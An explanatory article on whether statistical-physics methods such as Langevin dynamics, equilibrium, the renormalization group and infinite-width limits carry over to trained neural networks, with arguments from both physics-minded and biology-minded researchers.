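# How trained neural networks differ from physical systems, and which differences stop physics methods from working on them

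## What is compared when a neural network is likened to a physical system

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the function performs some task, such as telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Physicists have studied such networks since the 1980s using statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of bulk matter from the behaviour of its many small parts. Elizabeth Gardner used it to work out how much a very simple network can memorize. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton, whose early network models drew on the same physics, won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

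Researchers apply physics methods to neural networks by treating a network in training as a physical system that moves towards low energy while heat randomly disturbs it. Hardly any of them think the comparison is exact, but they disagree about how much the differences matter.

### A network in training

Zdeborová's *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists* describes the basic design of a neural network. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Each layer of the network multiplies the incoming list by a matrix of numbers called weights, applies a fixed non-linear function to every entry of the result, and passes the new list on. Layer l therefore computes z_l = σ(W_l z_(l−1)), where W_l is the matrix of weights and σ is the non-linear function. The last list is the output, which might be a single number near 1 for a dog and near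 −1 for a cat. Each entry in a layer is a neuron, the number of neurons in a layer is its width, and the number of layers is the network's depth. All the weights together form one long vector, θ.

The loss L(θ) is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (Ringel, Rubin and colleagues, 2025) gives a common choice, the squared difference between the output and the right answer, averaged over all the examples. The goal of training is to make L small. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which L rises fastest, so a small step the other way lowers L.

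Computing that gradient over millions of examples at every step would take too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a sample. Each step draws a minibatch of B examples at random, computes the average gradient g of the loss on those examples, and replaces θ by θ − ηg, where the learning rate η sets the step size. On average g equals the true gradient, but any particular g differs from it by a random amount. If C is the covariance of the gradient across examples, the error in g has a covariance of about C/B, so larger minibatches give less noise.

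A model with one weight and two training examples shows the effect. Suppose the losses on the two examples are ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ − 3)². Their average is ½(θ − 2)² plus a constant, which has its minimum at θ = 2. With B = 1, each step uses a gradient of either θ − 1 or θ − 3. At the minimum these are +1 and −1, so the weight moves up or down by η and never comes to rest. Theorists often avoid this by studying gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps and no noise, in which dθ/dt = −∇L.

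### A particle in a heat bath

The physical side of the comparison starts from a speck of matter in a liquid, which jitters because molecules keep hitting it. Paul Langevin wrote down an equation for its motion in 1908. In the form that Cugliandolo (2025), in *Introduction to Langevin Stochastic Processes*, presents, it reads

m dv/dt = F − γv + ξ(t).

Here m is the mass of the particle, v its velocity and F any outside force, such as the downhill pull of an energy E(x), where x is the particle's position. The other two terms come from the liquid, which physicists call the bath. They are a friction −γv and a random force ξ(t) that averages zero and is uncorrelated from one instant to the next. The strength of the random force is 2γT, with the temperature T in units of energy. The friction coefficient γ appears in both terms because the same molecules cause both effects, and the temperature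 sets the ratio between the strength of the random force and γ.

When friction is strong, the velocity adjusts almost at once and the inertia term drops out. After a change of the unit of time, the Langevin equation becomes

dx/dt = −dE/dx + √(2T) ξ(t),

where ξ now has unit strength. This is the version that resembles SGD: a step downhill plus a random kick.

No one can predict the path of a single particle from this equation, but the probability p(x) of finding it at each place follows a definite law. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, derive it by following the flow of probability. The downhill force carries probability towards low energy, at a rate of −(dE/dx)p. The kicks spread it from crowded places to empty ones, at a rate of −T dp/dx. If these two flows cancel everywhere, p stops changing, and the only p that makes them cancel is

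p(x) ∝ exp(−E(x)/T).

This is the Gibbs distribution, also called the Boltzmann distribution. Low-energy states are the most likely, and a higher temperature makes high-energy states more likely. The derivation requires that the force be the negative gradient of some energy and that the random kicks be equally strong in every direction and at every position. The energy must also rise enough at large distances to keep the particle from escaping.

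### What a temperature does

If the particle sits in a bowl, its energy is E = ½Hx², where the curvature H measures how steep the bowl is. The Gibbs distribution is proportional to exp(−Hx²/2T), which is a bell curve with variance T/H, so the particle strays less in a steeper bowl. Its mean energy is ½H times the variance, or T/2, which does not depend on the curvature.

Now let the bowl have two directions, one with curvature 1 and one with curvature 100, and let T be 0.02. The particle typically strays by about 0.14 in the shallow direction and 0.014 in the steep one. Yet the mean energy is ½ × 1 × 0.02 = 0.01 in the shallow direction and ½ × 100 × 0.0002 = 0.01 in the steep one. Physicists call this equal sharing of energy equipartition. It would also hold for a million directions, each with a different curvature.

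A physical temperature therefore does three things:

- It is one number. Two liquids of different thickness at the same T produce the same Gibbs distribution, although the particle takes longer to reach it in the thicker one.
- The bath sets it, independently of the system. Cugliandolo treats the bath as so large that contact with the particle does not alter it, and a steeper bowl leaves T where it was.
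- All directions share it. Someone who knows the curvatures and measures the variance in one direction can predict the variance in every other.

A direction in which the bowl is perfectly flat is an exception. With H = 0, nothing pulls the particle back, the variance of its position grows as 2Tt indefinitely, and no equilibrium exists in that direction. Cugliandolo works through the example of a particle confined along one axis and free along the other. Only the confined coordinate ever reaches the Gibbs distribution, although both are in contact with the same bath.

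### Stationary states and equilibrium

A system whose directions have different temperatures can keep circulating even after the distribution of its positions has settled. *Broken detailed balance and non-equilibrium dynamics in living systems* (Gnesotto, Mura and colleagues, 2017) describes two microscopic beads in a liquid, connected by springs to each other and to a fixed wall, each with its own heat bath. When one bath is five times as hot as the other, the beads' positions still settle into a fixed bell-shaped distribution, and a recording of their jitter looks at first glance like ordinary thermal motion. But when one bead's position is plotted against the other's, the point on average keeps circling the same way. This circulation vanishes only when the two temperatures are equal.

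The beads are in a stationary state, which means that the probabilities of all their states have stopped changing, but they are not in equilibrium. A system is stationary if each state gains probability as fast as it loses it. Equilibrium also requires detailed balance, which means that every transition happens as often as its reverse. Suppose a system with three states jumps from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, always at the same rate and never in the other direction. Each state keeps a probability of one third, so the system is stationary, but it is not in equilibrium because a steady current runs around the loop.

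*Getting More from Pushing Less* compares the two situations to magnetostatics, where steady electric currents produce an unchanging field, and electrostatics, where the charges sit still. The same work points out that currents change sign when time runs backwards. A film of a system in equilibrium is therefore as believable in reverse as forwards, and a film of the three-state loop is not. (Its vocabulary differs from the commoner one: it keeps the word "stationary" for equilibrium and calls the rest steady states.)

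In equilibrium, the energy and temperature determine all the probabilities, so they can be found without knowing how the system moves. There is no general method like this for a stationary state with currents, where the probabilities also depend on the details of the motion.

Physicists sometimes assign an effective temperature to a system out of equilibrium by taking a relation that holds in equilibrium, such as the one between the system's spontaneous jitter and its response to a small push, and solving it for temperature. Gnesotto and colleagues explain that for the hair bundles of a frog's inner ear, which have their own supply of energy, the effective temperature depends on the frequency of the push and can even be negative. They warn that having an effective temperature does not generally mean that a system behaves like one in equilibrium at that temperature.

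### Symmetry, conservation and scale

Physicists also bring ideas about symmetry to networks. Symmetry considerations dominate modern fundamental physics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003). A symmetry is a change that leaves something of interest unchanged. A sphere has a continuous symmetry because it looks the same after a turn through any angle, and a butterfly has a discrete symmetry because it looks the same in a mirror. In a network, a parameter symmetry is a change of the weights that leaves the network's function, and so its loss, unchanged. One example is swapping two neurons in a layer along with all their connections. Another is doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it, if σ is the popular function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A data symmetry is a change of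 the input under which the right answer stays the same or changes in a known way. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a small rotation.

In 1918 Emmy Noether proved that when a system's equations of motion follow from an action, each continuous symmetry of the action gives a conserved quantity. The action is a number that can be computed for any conceivable path, and it barely changes under small changes to the path the system actually takes. The conserved quantity is energy if the laws are the same at all times, momentum if they are the same at all places, and angular momentum if they are the same in all directions. The theorem does not cover friction, because no action of the ordinary kind produces it. A puck on a perfectly smooth, level rink keeps its momentum, but with a friction force −γv its momentum decays as exp(−γt/m), even though the rink is still uniform.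 Gradient flow resembles the extreme case in which friction overwhelms inertia, although certain combinations of weights do stay constant under it, for a related reason.

Coarse-graining replaces many fine-grained variables with fewer summary variables. For example, Gnesotto and colleagues divide the possible positions of their beads into boxes and record only which box the system is in. The renormalization group (RG) repeats coarse-graining, rescales after each round, and tracks how the description of the system changes.

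The simplest case is a long row of atomic magnets, or spins, each of which points up or down. A coupling K measures how strongly neighbours tend to align, relative to the temperature. Averaging over both directions of every second spin leaves a row of the same kind with a new coupling K′, given exactly by tanh K′ = (tanh K)². Closing the gaps and repeating the step shrinks the coupling towards zero. A coupling that starts at 1 becomes 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. So a row whose neighbouring spins are strongly aligned looks, at a large enough scale, like a set of independent spins.

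In two or three dimensions, the couplings approach fixed nonzero values at a critical temperature. Near that temperature, the effects of most microscopic details shrink with each round and only a few quantities grow. This is why materials made of different atoms behave alike near such a transition, and why crude models can succeed. The spins above belong to the Ising model of magnetism, which, as Zdeborová remarks, contains no details of any specific material and yet explains how magnets lose their magnetism when heated. Dropping fine detail is safe where there is scale separation, a gap between fine and coarse behaviour that keeps the resulting error small and bounded.

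### The dictionary

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, pair neural network terms with physics terms. Four of these pairs matter most to the comparison.

| In training | In physics | Role in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Energy | Its slope drives the motion, and its lowest points correspond to the states of lowest energy |
| Weights | Microscopic degrees of freedom, such as spins | Their values together make up the state of the system |
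| SGD noise | Effective temperature | Random kicks make the system explore as well as descend |
| Over-parameterization | Thermodynamic limit | Fluctuations vanish, and a few bulk quantities describe the whole |

The thermodynamic limit is the limit of infinitely many particles, in which a gas has a definite pressure although its molecules move at random. Some theorists liken this limit to over-parameterization, which means having more weights than the training examples require. Others liken it to width. Helias and colleagues, for example, use the term for a large number of neurons with a limited number of training examples. The two readings can differ, since a narrow network with very little data is over-parameterized but not wide.

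The entry for temperature makes sense in the one-weight model. If u is the distance of θ from its minimum at 2, each step of SGD turns u into (1 − η)u plus or minus η, and the variance of u settles at η/(2 − η), or about η/2 when η is small. A particle in the same bowl, with curvature 1, has a variance of T. So the weight jitters like a particle at temperature η/2, and with minibatches of B examples (drawn with replacement) the temperature falls to η/(2B). This agrees with Huang and Deng's rule that the effective temperature is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. With only one weight, though, the comparison can hardly fail, because T has only one variance to match. In a real network, the same T would have to fit the variance in many directions.

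Researchers can design training so that the match is exact. In Langevin training, which Ringel and colleagues use as a tractable stand-in for SGD, they compute the full gradient and add artificial noise of equal strength to every weight. The weights eventually follow the Gibbs distribution exp(−L/T), provided the loss includes a term that keeps them from growing without limit. Ordinary SGD is not guaranteed to reach this distribution.

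Huang and Deng also warn about the first line of the dictionary, writing that the loss is "not a physical Hamiltonian in a strict sense". A Hamiltonian is the function that gives a physical system's energy in each state and determines its equations of motion. The loss depends on the data, and it typically changes when the training procedure changes during training. They keep the analogy because it has been fruitful.

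### The differences in dispute

Researchers who use the dictionary and researchers who distrust it argue mainly about the following points.

- The noise in SGD comes from the training examples and varies with the weights, while the kicks in a liquid come from a bath that the particle does not affect.
- Training may stop before the weights reach any stationary state, or may reach one in which currents still circulate.
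- Training follows from no action of the ordinary kind, so whatever it conserves needs another explanation than the textbook form of Noether's theorem.
- Designers choose many of the symmetries of a network, whereas nature fixes those of a crystal or an electric field.
- Some theorists read the successive layers of a network as successive steps of the RG, and others doubt that layers coarse-grain in the sense the RG needs.
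- Many physical systems have a clear gap between fine and coarse behaviour, and it is uncertain whether networks have one.
- Electrons stay as they are, but engineers select networks for performance and keep redesigning them, which is why Ringel and colleagues think networks more akin to biological systems than to physical ones.

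## The case that physics methods carry over

Some theorists expect a physics-like theory of training despite these differences. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for one in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They call this theory "learning mechanics", after classical, statistical and quantum mechanics, because the gradient moves a network's weights much as a force moves an object.

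They want a theory that starts from the training rule and predicts coarse quantities, such as the loss or the overall curvature, rather than every weight. Its predictions should be precise enough for an experiment to prove them wrong. The theory would describe typical behaviour, whereas much of the older learning theory proves guarantees for the worst case. They also expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, since every branch of physics fails somewhere, so a counterexample with a dozen neurons would be only weak evidence against their view.

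### Known equations, unknown regularities

The architecture (the arrangement of the layers), the data, the loss and the learning rule determine a training run. An experimenter knows all four, so they can write down the equations of motion instead of inferring them from observations. They can also record every weight and gradient at every step, then rerun the training with one thing changed. Simon and colleagues write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden." They see the obstacle as complexity, since billions of weights affect one another non-linearly and the outcome depends subtly on settings such as the learning rate.

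Physics has often found large-scale laws before the microscopic laws that explain them. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, based on research with Boris Hanin, recall that thermodynamics began as a set of empirical laws about steam engines. Maxwell, Boltzmann and Gibbs explained those laws much later by the motion of molecules, whose existence was still controversial. People design the neurons in a neural network, so they know the microscopic law from the start. They don't know the large-scale regularities, above all why training produces one function and not another.

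The fact that networks are artifacts clearly does not alone rule out studying them with physics. The steam engine was an artifact too, and Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, adds that condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, arguably deals mainly with unnatural phenomena.

The claim that nothing is hidden does not extend to the law that generated the data. An experimenter has the training examples but not this law, and performance on new examples depends on it. Simon and colleagues concede that nobody has found a simple description of real data. Zdeborová argued in 2020 that a theory must treat architecture, algorithm and the structure of the data together. The statistical physics of networks that began in the 1980s fell short on all three, because it assumed unstructured inputs, covered networks of at most two layers, and did not solve gradient-based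 training in closed form.

Zdeborová nevertheless argued that physicists had something to offer. She compared machine learning to the physics of light and matter in the early twentieth century, when existing theory could not explain experimental results such as the photoelectric effect. In her view, the field had mathematicians who wanted full rigour and engineers who wanted lower error rates, but it lacked people who ran experiments purely to understand and theorists who explained the results with simplified models.

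Such models would still be too complex to use if every group of parts in a system interacted in its own way. Roberts counts about 2^N possible groups among N parts, each with its own interaction strength to measure, which for 100 parts is about 10^30 strengths. Physical theories are tractable because they are sparse, meaning they include few of these interactions. If only pairs interact, 100 parts have 4,950 strengths, and if the parts sit in a row and affect only their neighbours, they have about 100. The neurons in a fully connected layer have no such neighbours, so a simple theory of networks needs another source of sparsity, which Roberts and Yaida find in the network's width.

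### The tools that the two fields share

Simon and colleagues list five kinds of tool in deep learning theory and match each with tools from physics. The table below shows some of their examples.

| Kind of tool | In deep learning | In physics |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable settings | Deep networks without the non-linear function σ | Harmonic oscillator, hydrogen atom, Ising model |
| Simplifying limits | Infinite width or depth, very small initial weights | Thermodynamic limit, classical limit of quantum mechanics |
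| Simple empirical laws | Neural scaling laws, edge of stability | Laws of Kepler, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm |
| Study of system parameters | Effect of step size on curvature, rules for changing settings with width | Scaling analysis, chaotic and ordered regimes |
| Universal phenomena | Similar internal representations in different models | Critical phenomena, RG flow |

(Neural scaling laws relate the loss to network size, data and computation by power laws, and the edge of stability is a regime in which the largest curvature hovers near 2/η.)

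One solvable example is a network with two weights in a row and no σ, so that its output is abx. If the right answer is sx, the loss is ½(s − ab)². When a and b start equal and small, gradient flow makes their product u = ab obey du/dt = 2u(s − u). This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population whose growth is limited by food. From u = 0.001, the network gets halfway to a slope of s = 4 in about 1.0 units of time, and halfway to s = 1 in about 3.5. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and coauthors showed that, for suitable data and initial weights, training a deep linear network splits into many independent equations of this kind. The network therefore learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Simon and colleagues report similar behaviour in non-linear networks.

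Physics also offers a possible explanation for why training does not get stuck. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, draws on Giorgio Parisi's work on energy landscapes with very many dimensions. A point is a local minimum only if the loss rises in every direction around it. If the loss were equally likely to rise or fall in each of 100 independent directions, the chance that it would rise in all of them would be about 1 in 10^30. Real curvatures are not independent, but local minima with a loss far above the lowest value are still exponentially rare. Most flat points at that loss are saddles, where the loss falls in some directions. Ganguli says this may be a key reason why networks reach a low training error.

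### Replies to sceptics

The most obvious objection is that able people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues answer that the successes that need explaining are recent, that many more researchers now study them, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Another objection is that large language models are too complicated for first-principles theory. They reply that partial theories already help with practical tasks, such as carrying training settings over from small models to large ones.

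Other sceptics think such a theory would focus on the wrong thing. One objection is that what matters is how a model behaves, and a theory of weights may be too fine-grained to help explain that. Simon and colleagues accept that several levels of study are necessary. They compare their own project to physics, the search for interpretable mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and goals to psychology. Another objection is that what matters is the data. They agree that a theory of data is necessary, but add that someone must still explain how a network learns from it.

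The last objection they answer is that AI will work out the theory before people do. They think AI is unlikely to do this suddenly and in isolation, and they expect human experts to stay involved for a transitional period. They also argue that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand, whether people or AI discover it. This second argument does not depend on the forecast, which could be wrong.

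These objections are all about whether a theory is possible or worth having. None is about whether networks meet the premises of particular physics methods, such as thermal noise or equilibrium. The table of tools does not settle that either, because it mostly matches ways of working. Seeing which premises a method uses requires working through it in detail.

### Why a wide random network is Gaussian

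The best-understood case is the limit of infinite width. Before training, a network's weights are random, so its output on any given input is random too. In the 1990s Radford Neal studied networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) and found that the distribution of this output is close to Gaussian when the layer is wide. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, proves the infinite-width result for any fixed depth and under weak assumptions about the weights.

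Suppose a hidden layer has n neurons, and neuron j receives a weighted sum h_j and outputs σ(h_j). The next layer computes sums of the form f = W_1σ(h_1) + … + W_nσ(h_n), where the weights are independent with mean zero and variance κ/n, for some constant κ. Dividing the variance by n keeps the sum from exploding or vanishing as the layer gets wider.

1. With one hidden layer and a fixed input, f is a sum of n independent terms, none of which dominates. By the central limit theorem, its distribution approaches a bell curve as n grows.
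2. The outputs for two different inputs use the same weights, so they are correlated. The many-variable version of the theorem makes them jointly Gaussian. A random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is a Gaussian process, and its means and covariances determine everything else about it.
3. Two neurons in the next layer receive the same values σ(h_j), so they are not independent. If those values happen to be large, both neurons vary widely. Once the values are fixed, however, the two neurons are independent and nearly Gaussian, each with variance κ times the average of σ(h_j)² over the layer.
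4. As n grows, the law of large numbers drives that average to a fixed number. The two neurons then no longer share any source of randomness and become independent.
5. In deeper layers, the values in the average are themselves slightly dependent. The core of Hanin's proof shows that this dependence is weak enough for the law of large numbers to hold anyway, so the argument can repeat layer by layer.

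The same steps give each layer's covariance from the previous layer's. If u and v are Gaussian with the previous layer's covariance, the new covariance is κ times the average of σ(u)σ(v). When σ is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, the average of σ(u)² is half the variance of u, so choosing κ = 2 keeps the variance constant from layer to layer.

### How depth spoils the limit

At finite width, the average in step 4 still fluctuates a little, and the fluctuations build up with depth. Roberts and Yaida calculate this buildup exactly for networks without σ. They set κ = 1, which keeps the average signal strength constant. With κ = 1.1, the average strength would grow about 14,000-fold over 100 layers, and with κ = 0.9 it would shrink about 38,000-fold. They call κ = 1 critical, by analogy with the critical temperature of a magnet.

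Let q be the mean square of the n values in a layer. Given q, every value in the next layer is Gaussian with variance q. The next layer's mean square is therefore q times the average of n squared standard Gaussian numbers, which has mean 1 and variance 2/n. Each layer thus leaves the mean of q unchanged but multiplies the mean of q² by 1 + 2/n. The first layer is exactly Gaussian if its weights are, so after L layers the total factor is

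(1 + 2/n)^(L−1) ≈ 1 + 2(L − 1)/n.

This factor measures how far the output is from Gaussian. The mean fourth power of a Gaussian variable is three times the square of its variance, and the output's mean fourth power is that value multiplied by this factor. If L and n grow with their ratio r = L/n fixed, the factor tends to e^(2r).

| Width n | Depth L | L/n | Excess from the simple estimate, 2(L − 1)/n | Exact excess |
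|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 18% | 20% |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 198% | 610% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 200% | 636% |

The simple estimate works well when the network is much wider than it is deep. When depth equals width, the estimate is too small by a factor of three, and making the network ten times wider and deeper does not make it more accurate. Adding molecules to a gas is enough to suppress its fluctuations, but a network with many neurons can still be far from the Gaussian limit if it has too many layers for its width.

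Roberts and Yaida find that the ratio L/n plays the same role for other choices of σ if the initial weights are tuned to a critical value. When the ratio is large, the signal explodes for some random draws of the weights and dies out for others, and the network is useless in practice. They argue that most practical networks have a fairly small ratio, so the first correction to the Gaussian limit should describe them well. Residual connections, which let a signal skip layers, allow somewhat deeper networks.

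### Which premises the calculation used

The calculation needed many summands of similar size that depend on one another only weakly, but the weights do not have to be Gaussian. Hanin requires only mean zero, a fixed variance (before the division by n) and finite higher moments, so each weight could be set by a coin toss between two values. Biases, the random constants that many networks add to each neuron's sum, are an exception. Each bias is a single term that is not averaged with others, so it must either be Gaussian or shrink as the width grows.

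The argument does not depend on equilibrium, because it does not involve change over time. It also does not depend on a conserved energy, a temperature or a natural origin. The network's artificial origin even helps, because the random number generator that sets the weights makes them independent by design, whereas a theorist of gases has to justify a similar assumption about molecules. But this success is limited, because the theorem describes a network before training.

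### Where the simplest limit stops

The limit extends to training. If each output weight is a_j/√n, with a_j of order 1, then the gradient of f with respect to a_j is σ(h_j)/√n, so a training step moves each a_j by order 1/√n. Each of these n moves changes the output by about 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n, all in the same direction, so together they change it by order 1. With a million neurons, each a_j moves by about a thousandth while the output changes substantially.

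Because the weights hardly move, the network's output f stays nearly linear in them throughout training. For the squared loss and small steps, training then becomes a form of linear regression, which theorists can solve from start to finish without assuming equilibrium.

The drawback is that the hidden neurons also barely change. Their responses to the input, which researchers call features, stay almost as random as they were before training. Theorists call this the lazy regime. Real networks learn features, and Simon and colleagues note that the linear theory often overestimates how many examples a network needs. Later work relaxes the limit in three ways.

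Roberts and Yaida study networks of finite width. They expand the trained network in powers of how far the weights have moved, which in general gives infinitely many terms. At infinite width, only the initial function and its first derivative matter. Corrections of order 1/n, where n is the width, add the second and third derivatives, which are enough for features to change and for the result to depend on the learning algorithm. The expansion then has four terms instead of two, which is still sparse in the way Roberts asks for.

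Other theorists keep the width n infinite but divide the output by n instead of √n. In this "rich regime", each neuron contributes so little that its weights must move by an amount of order 1 to change the output. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and coauthors in which a network of 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three. When they multiply the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grow and cluster around the three directions that the smaller network uses. When they multiply it by 30, the loss still falls but the weights hardly move. Roberts and Yaida's statement that infinitely wide networks cannot learn features therefore holds for the 1/√n scaling but not for every infinite-width limit.

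In the third approach, which Helias and colleagues present, the width and the number of training examples grow in proportion, and the features adapt to the task. But this theory computes the distribution of weights that Langevin training reaches in equilibrium, so it assumes equilibrium, which the original Gaussian limit did not. That assumption would need separate support for ordinary SGD. The rich limit does not need it because it follows the training process itself.

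Researchers don't yet know whether real networks are close to any of these limits. A common belief, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, is that a finite network is a noisy approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Nobody has yet stated it precisely or proved it. The hypothesis implies that a finite network needs less computation than an infinite one but generally performs worse, so finding a general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide would refute it.

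## The case that networks are the wrong kind of object for physics

Ringel and colleagues are field theorists who wrote a long review to show that field theory helps to explain deep learning, and they begin with a case against their own project. Physicists admire short, general laws that underlie complicated appearances, such as Snell's law for the bending of light at a surface and Carnot's limit on the efficiency of every heat engine. Networks, however, came from software engineers who tried many designs and kept the ones that coped with complex tasks, much as natural selection keeps organisms that cope with their surroundings. In biology, Ringel and colleagues write, "complexity is a fact of life". A theorist who strips the complexity from a network may remove what makes it work.

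### The paradox of a simple law

The review turns this worry into a paradox, which runs as follows.

1. Suppose someone finds a linear equation, similar to Schrödinger's equation in quantum mechanics, that describes every trained transformer (the type of network behind today's language models).
2. Theorists have good tools for linear equations, so they could work out what a transformer does without running one.
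3. The transformer would then be equivalent to a linear model, which computes its output as a weighted sum of fixed features of the input.
4. Researchers have studied linear models extensively, and none of them performs like a transformer.
5. It is therefore hard to believe that such an equation exists.

The lazy regime fits this argument, since its law is linear and Ringel and colleagues call it less powerful than ordinary deep learning.

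As a general proof, though, the paradox has two gaps. The first is that linear equations can be very hard to solve. The force on a particle in a heat bath may be complicated and non-linear, yet the equation for the particle's probability distribution p is always linear, so any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. The equation for p is also linear when a network is trained with Langevin dynamics. But if the network has a million weights, p is a function of a million variables, and a table of p with only ten values per weight would have 10^1,000,000 entries. Schrödinger's equation, which is also linear, has the same problem with many particles. A linear law for transformers could therefore be true without providing a substitute that takes less computation.

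The other gap is that the linear models that failed mostly used features people had fixed in advance. Suppose each input is a list of 100 numbers, all +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the 3rd, the 17th and the 58th. No weighted sum of the 100 numbers gives this answer. A linear model can include the product of every triple, but there are 161,700 triples, and ordinary regression generally needs about as many examples as it has features. A network that finds the right triple has learned a simple law that nobody could have written down before training.

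The paradox makes it implausible that theorists could state in advance a simple law that gives a transformer's answer to any input with little computation. It does not apply to laws about other quantities, such as the average loss.

### Averages instead of solutions

Ringel and colleagues similarly reply that physicists who study complex systems have faced this paradox before, and get around it by predicting statistics instead of solving individual cases.

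One of their examples is 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. An instance has N variables, each true or false, and M clauses such as "A is true or B is false or C is true". The task is to find values that satisfy every clause. No known method does this quickly for all instances. But if the clauses are random, a given set of values satisfies each one with probability 7/8, so the average number of solutions is 2^N × (7/8)^M. With 1,000 variables and 6,000 clauses, this average is about 10^−47, so we know without solving any instance that almost none of them has a solution.

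With 5,000 clauses, the formula gives an average of about 100 billion solutions, but a typical instance has none. A few rare instances have so many solutions that they pull up the average. Physicists developed methods for handling such averages while studying spin glasses, magnets whose atoms pull one another in conflicting directions. Those methods put the threshold for large instances at about 4.27 clauses per variable. Many numbers define an instance, but this ratio alone determines what is typical.

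Large random matrices are another of their examples. Finding the eigenvalues of an n-by-n matrix takes a number of steps proportional to n³. Yet if the entries of a symmetric matrix are random and independent, the histogram of its eigenvalues approaches a semicircle as n grows, for many different distributions of the entries.

This reply works only if there is an ensemble, a population of cases with known statistics. The theorist defines that population when the clauses are random, but instances from chip design are not random, and the ratio of clauses to variables is a poor guide to how hard they are. A theory of networks can average over random initial weights, but not over real text and photographs, because their distribution is unknown. An average also leaves out what distinguishes one trained model from another, which is often what users want to know.

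The review bases its optimism on results that have this limitation. Besides the Gaussian limit, it cites recipes for carrying training settings from small networks to large ones. Theorists derived these recipes by analyzing the start of training, yet they seem to work throughout. The review also cites scaling laws, which predict the performance of models such as ChatGPT from two constants, though it notes that relying on these predictions takes some faith in the law. None of these results predicts what a model will answer to a particular question. Ringel and colleagues also warn theorists against "solutions" whose equations take more computing to solve than training the network.

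In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram argues from computational irreducibility, the property of a process whose outcome nobody can find faster than by running it. He concludes that machine learning will have no general science of the traditional mathematical kind, only limited pockets where shortcuts exist. The gas laws are such a pocket in his terms, because they hold even though nobody can shortcut the paths of all the molecules in a gas. His argument counts against a complete account of a network, but it doesn't establish how large the pockets are, and a physicist might be content with a large one.

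### The comparison with biology

Chris Olah, who helped found the search for mechanisms inside trained networks, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the comparison with organisms. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) argues that deep learning has "a kind of biological beauty", in reply to the common complaint that it is scientifically boring because bigger models beat clever ideas. Evolution produces intricate creatures by following simple rules, and gradient descent produces intricate networks in the same way. On this view, researchers can learn little about a network from the simplicity of its training rule and have to look inside it to learn more.

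Olah's earlier rough note, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), says that analogies with physics encourage people to take a broader view, while analogies with biology suggest looking at details. For example, networks trained separately often develop the same internal features, much as dolphins and bats evolved echolocation separately. A neuron can also respond to several unrelated things, just as a gene can have several unrelated effects. Olah notes limits to the analogies too. Biologists study recurring patterns in gene networks with methods that assume few connections, whereas most artificial neurons connect to very many others.

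Olah's writing gives little support to the view that physics has no place in the study of networks. The note calls these analogies weaker and more exploratory than the connections with physics, and the later essay assigns each style of work its own scale. The ideal gas law, for example, works until the gas condenses, and predicting when that will happen takes a finer theory. Olah's candidate for a similar case in networks is the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the word that came after it will come next again. When language models acquire induction heads during training, their loss curve shows a visible bump. Studying mechanisms explains this bump, which a theory of smooth loss curves would miss.

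### What the biological approach has found

The fullest example of this style of work is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. A single neuron often has several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a more readable replacement model with 30 million features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They then tested their account by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

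In one case the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The trace ran from features for Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin, and it also included a shortcut that skipped Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model output Sacramento. In another case the model was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the second line began, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". They found planned words like these in about half of the poems they examined.

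Lindsey and colleagues found that the model picks its rhyme before writing the line, which a physicist could not have learned from a loss curve. But their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small part of the mechanism. Their most consistent finding, they say, is the massive complexity behind even simple answers. They also warn that a safety audit based on the method could easily miss the computation that matters.

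Some of this complexity may come from the tools. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, late 2026), Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that researchers misread the early evidence for tangled neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with network size and training data unchanged. For the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits suggest that roughly 90 per cent of neuron responses have one main job and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained, though the exact figures depend on what counts as one job. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the work but points out that nobody can tell whether the results carry over to the leading laboratories' unpublished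 architectures.

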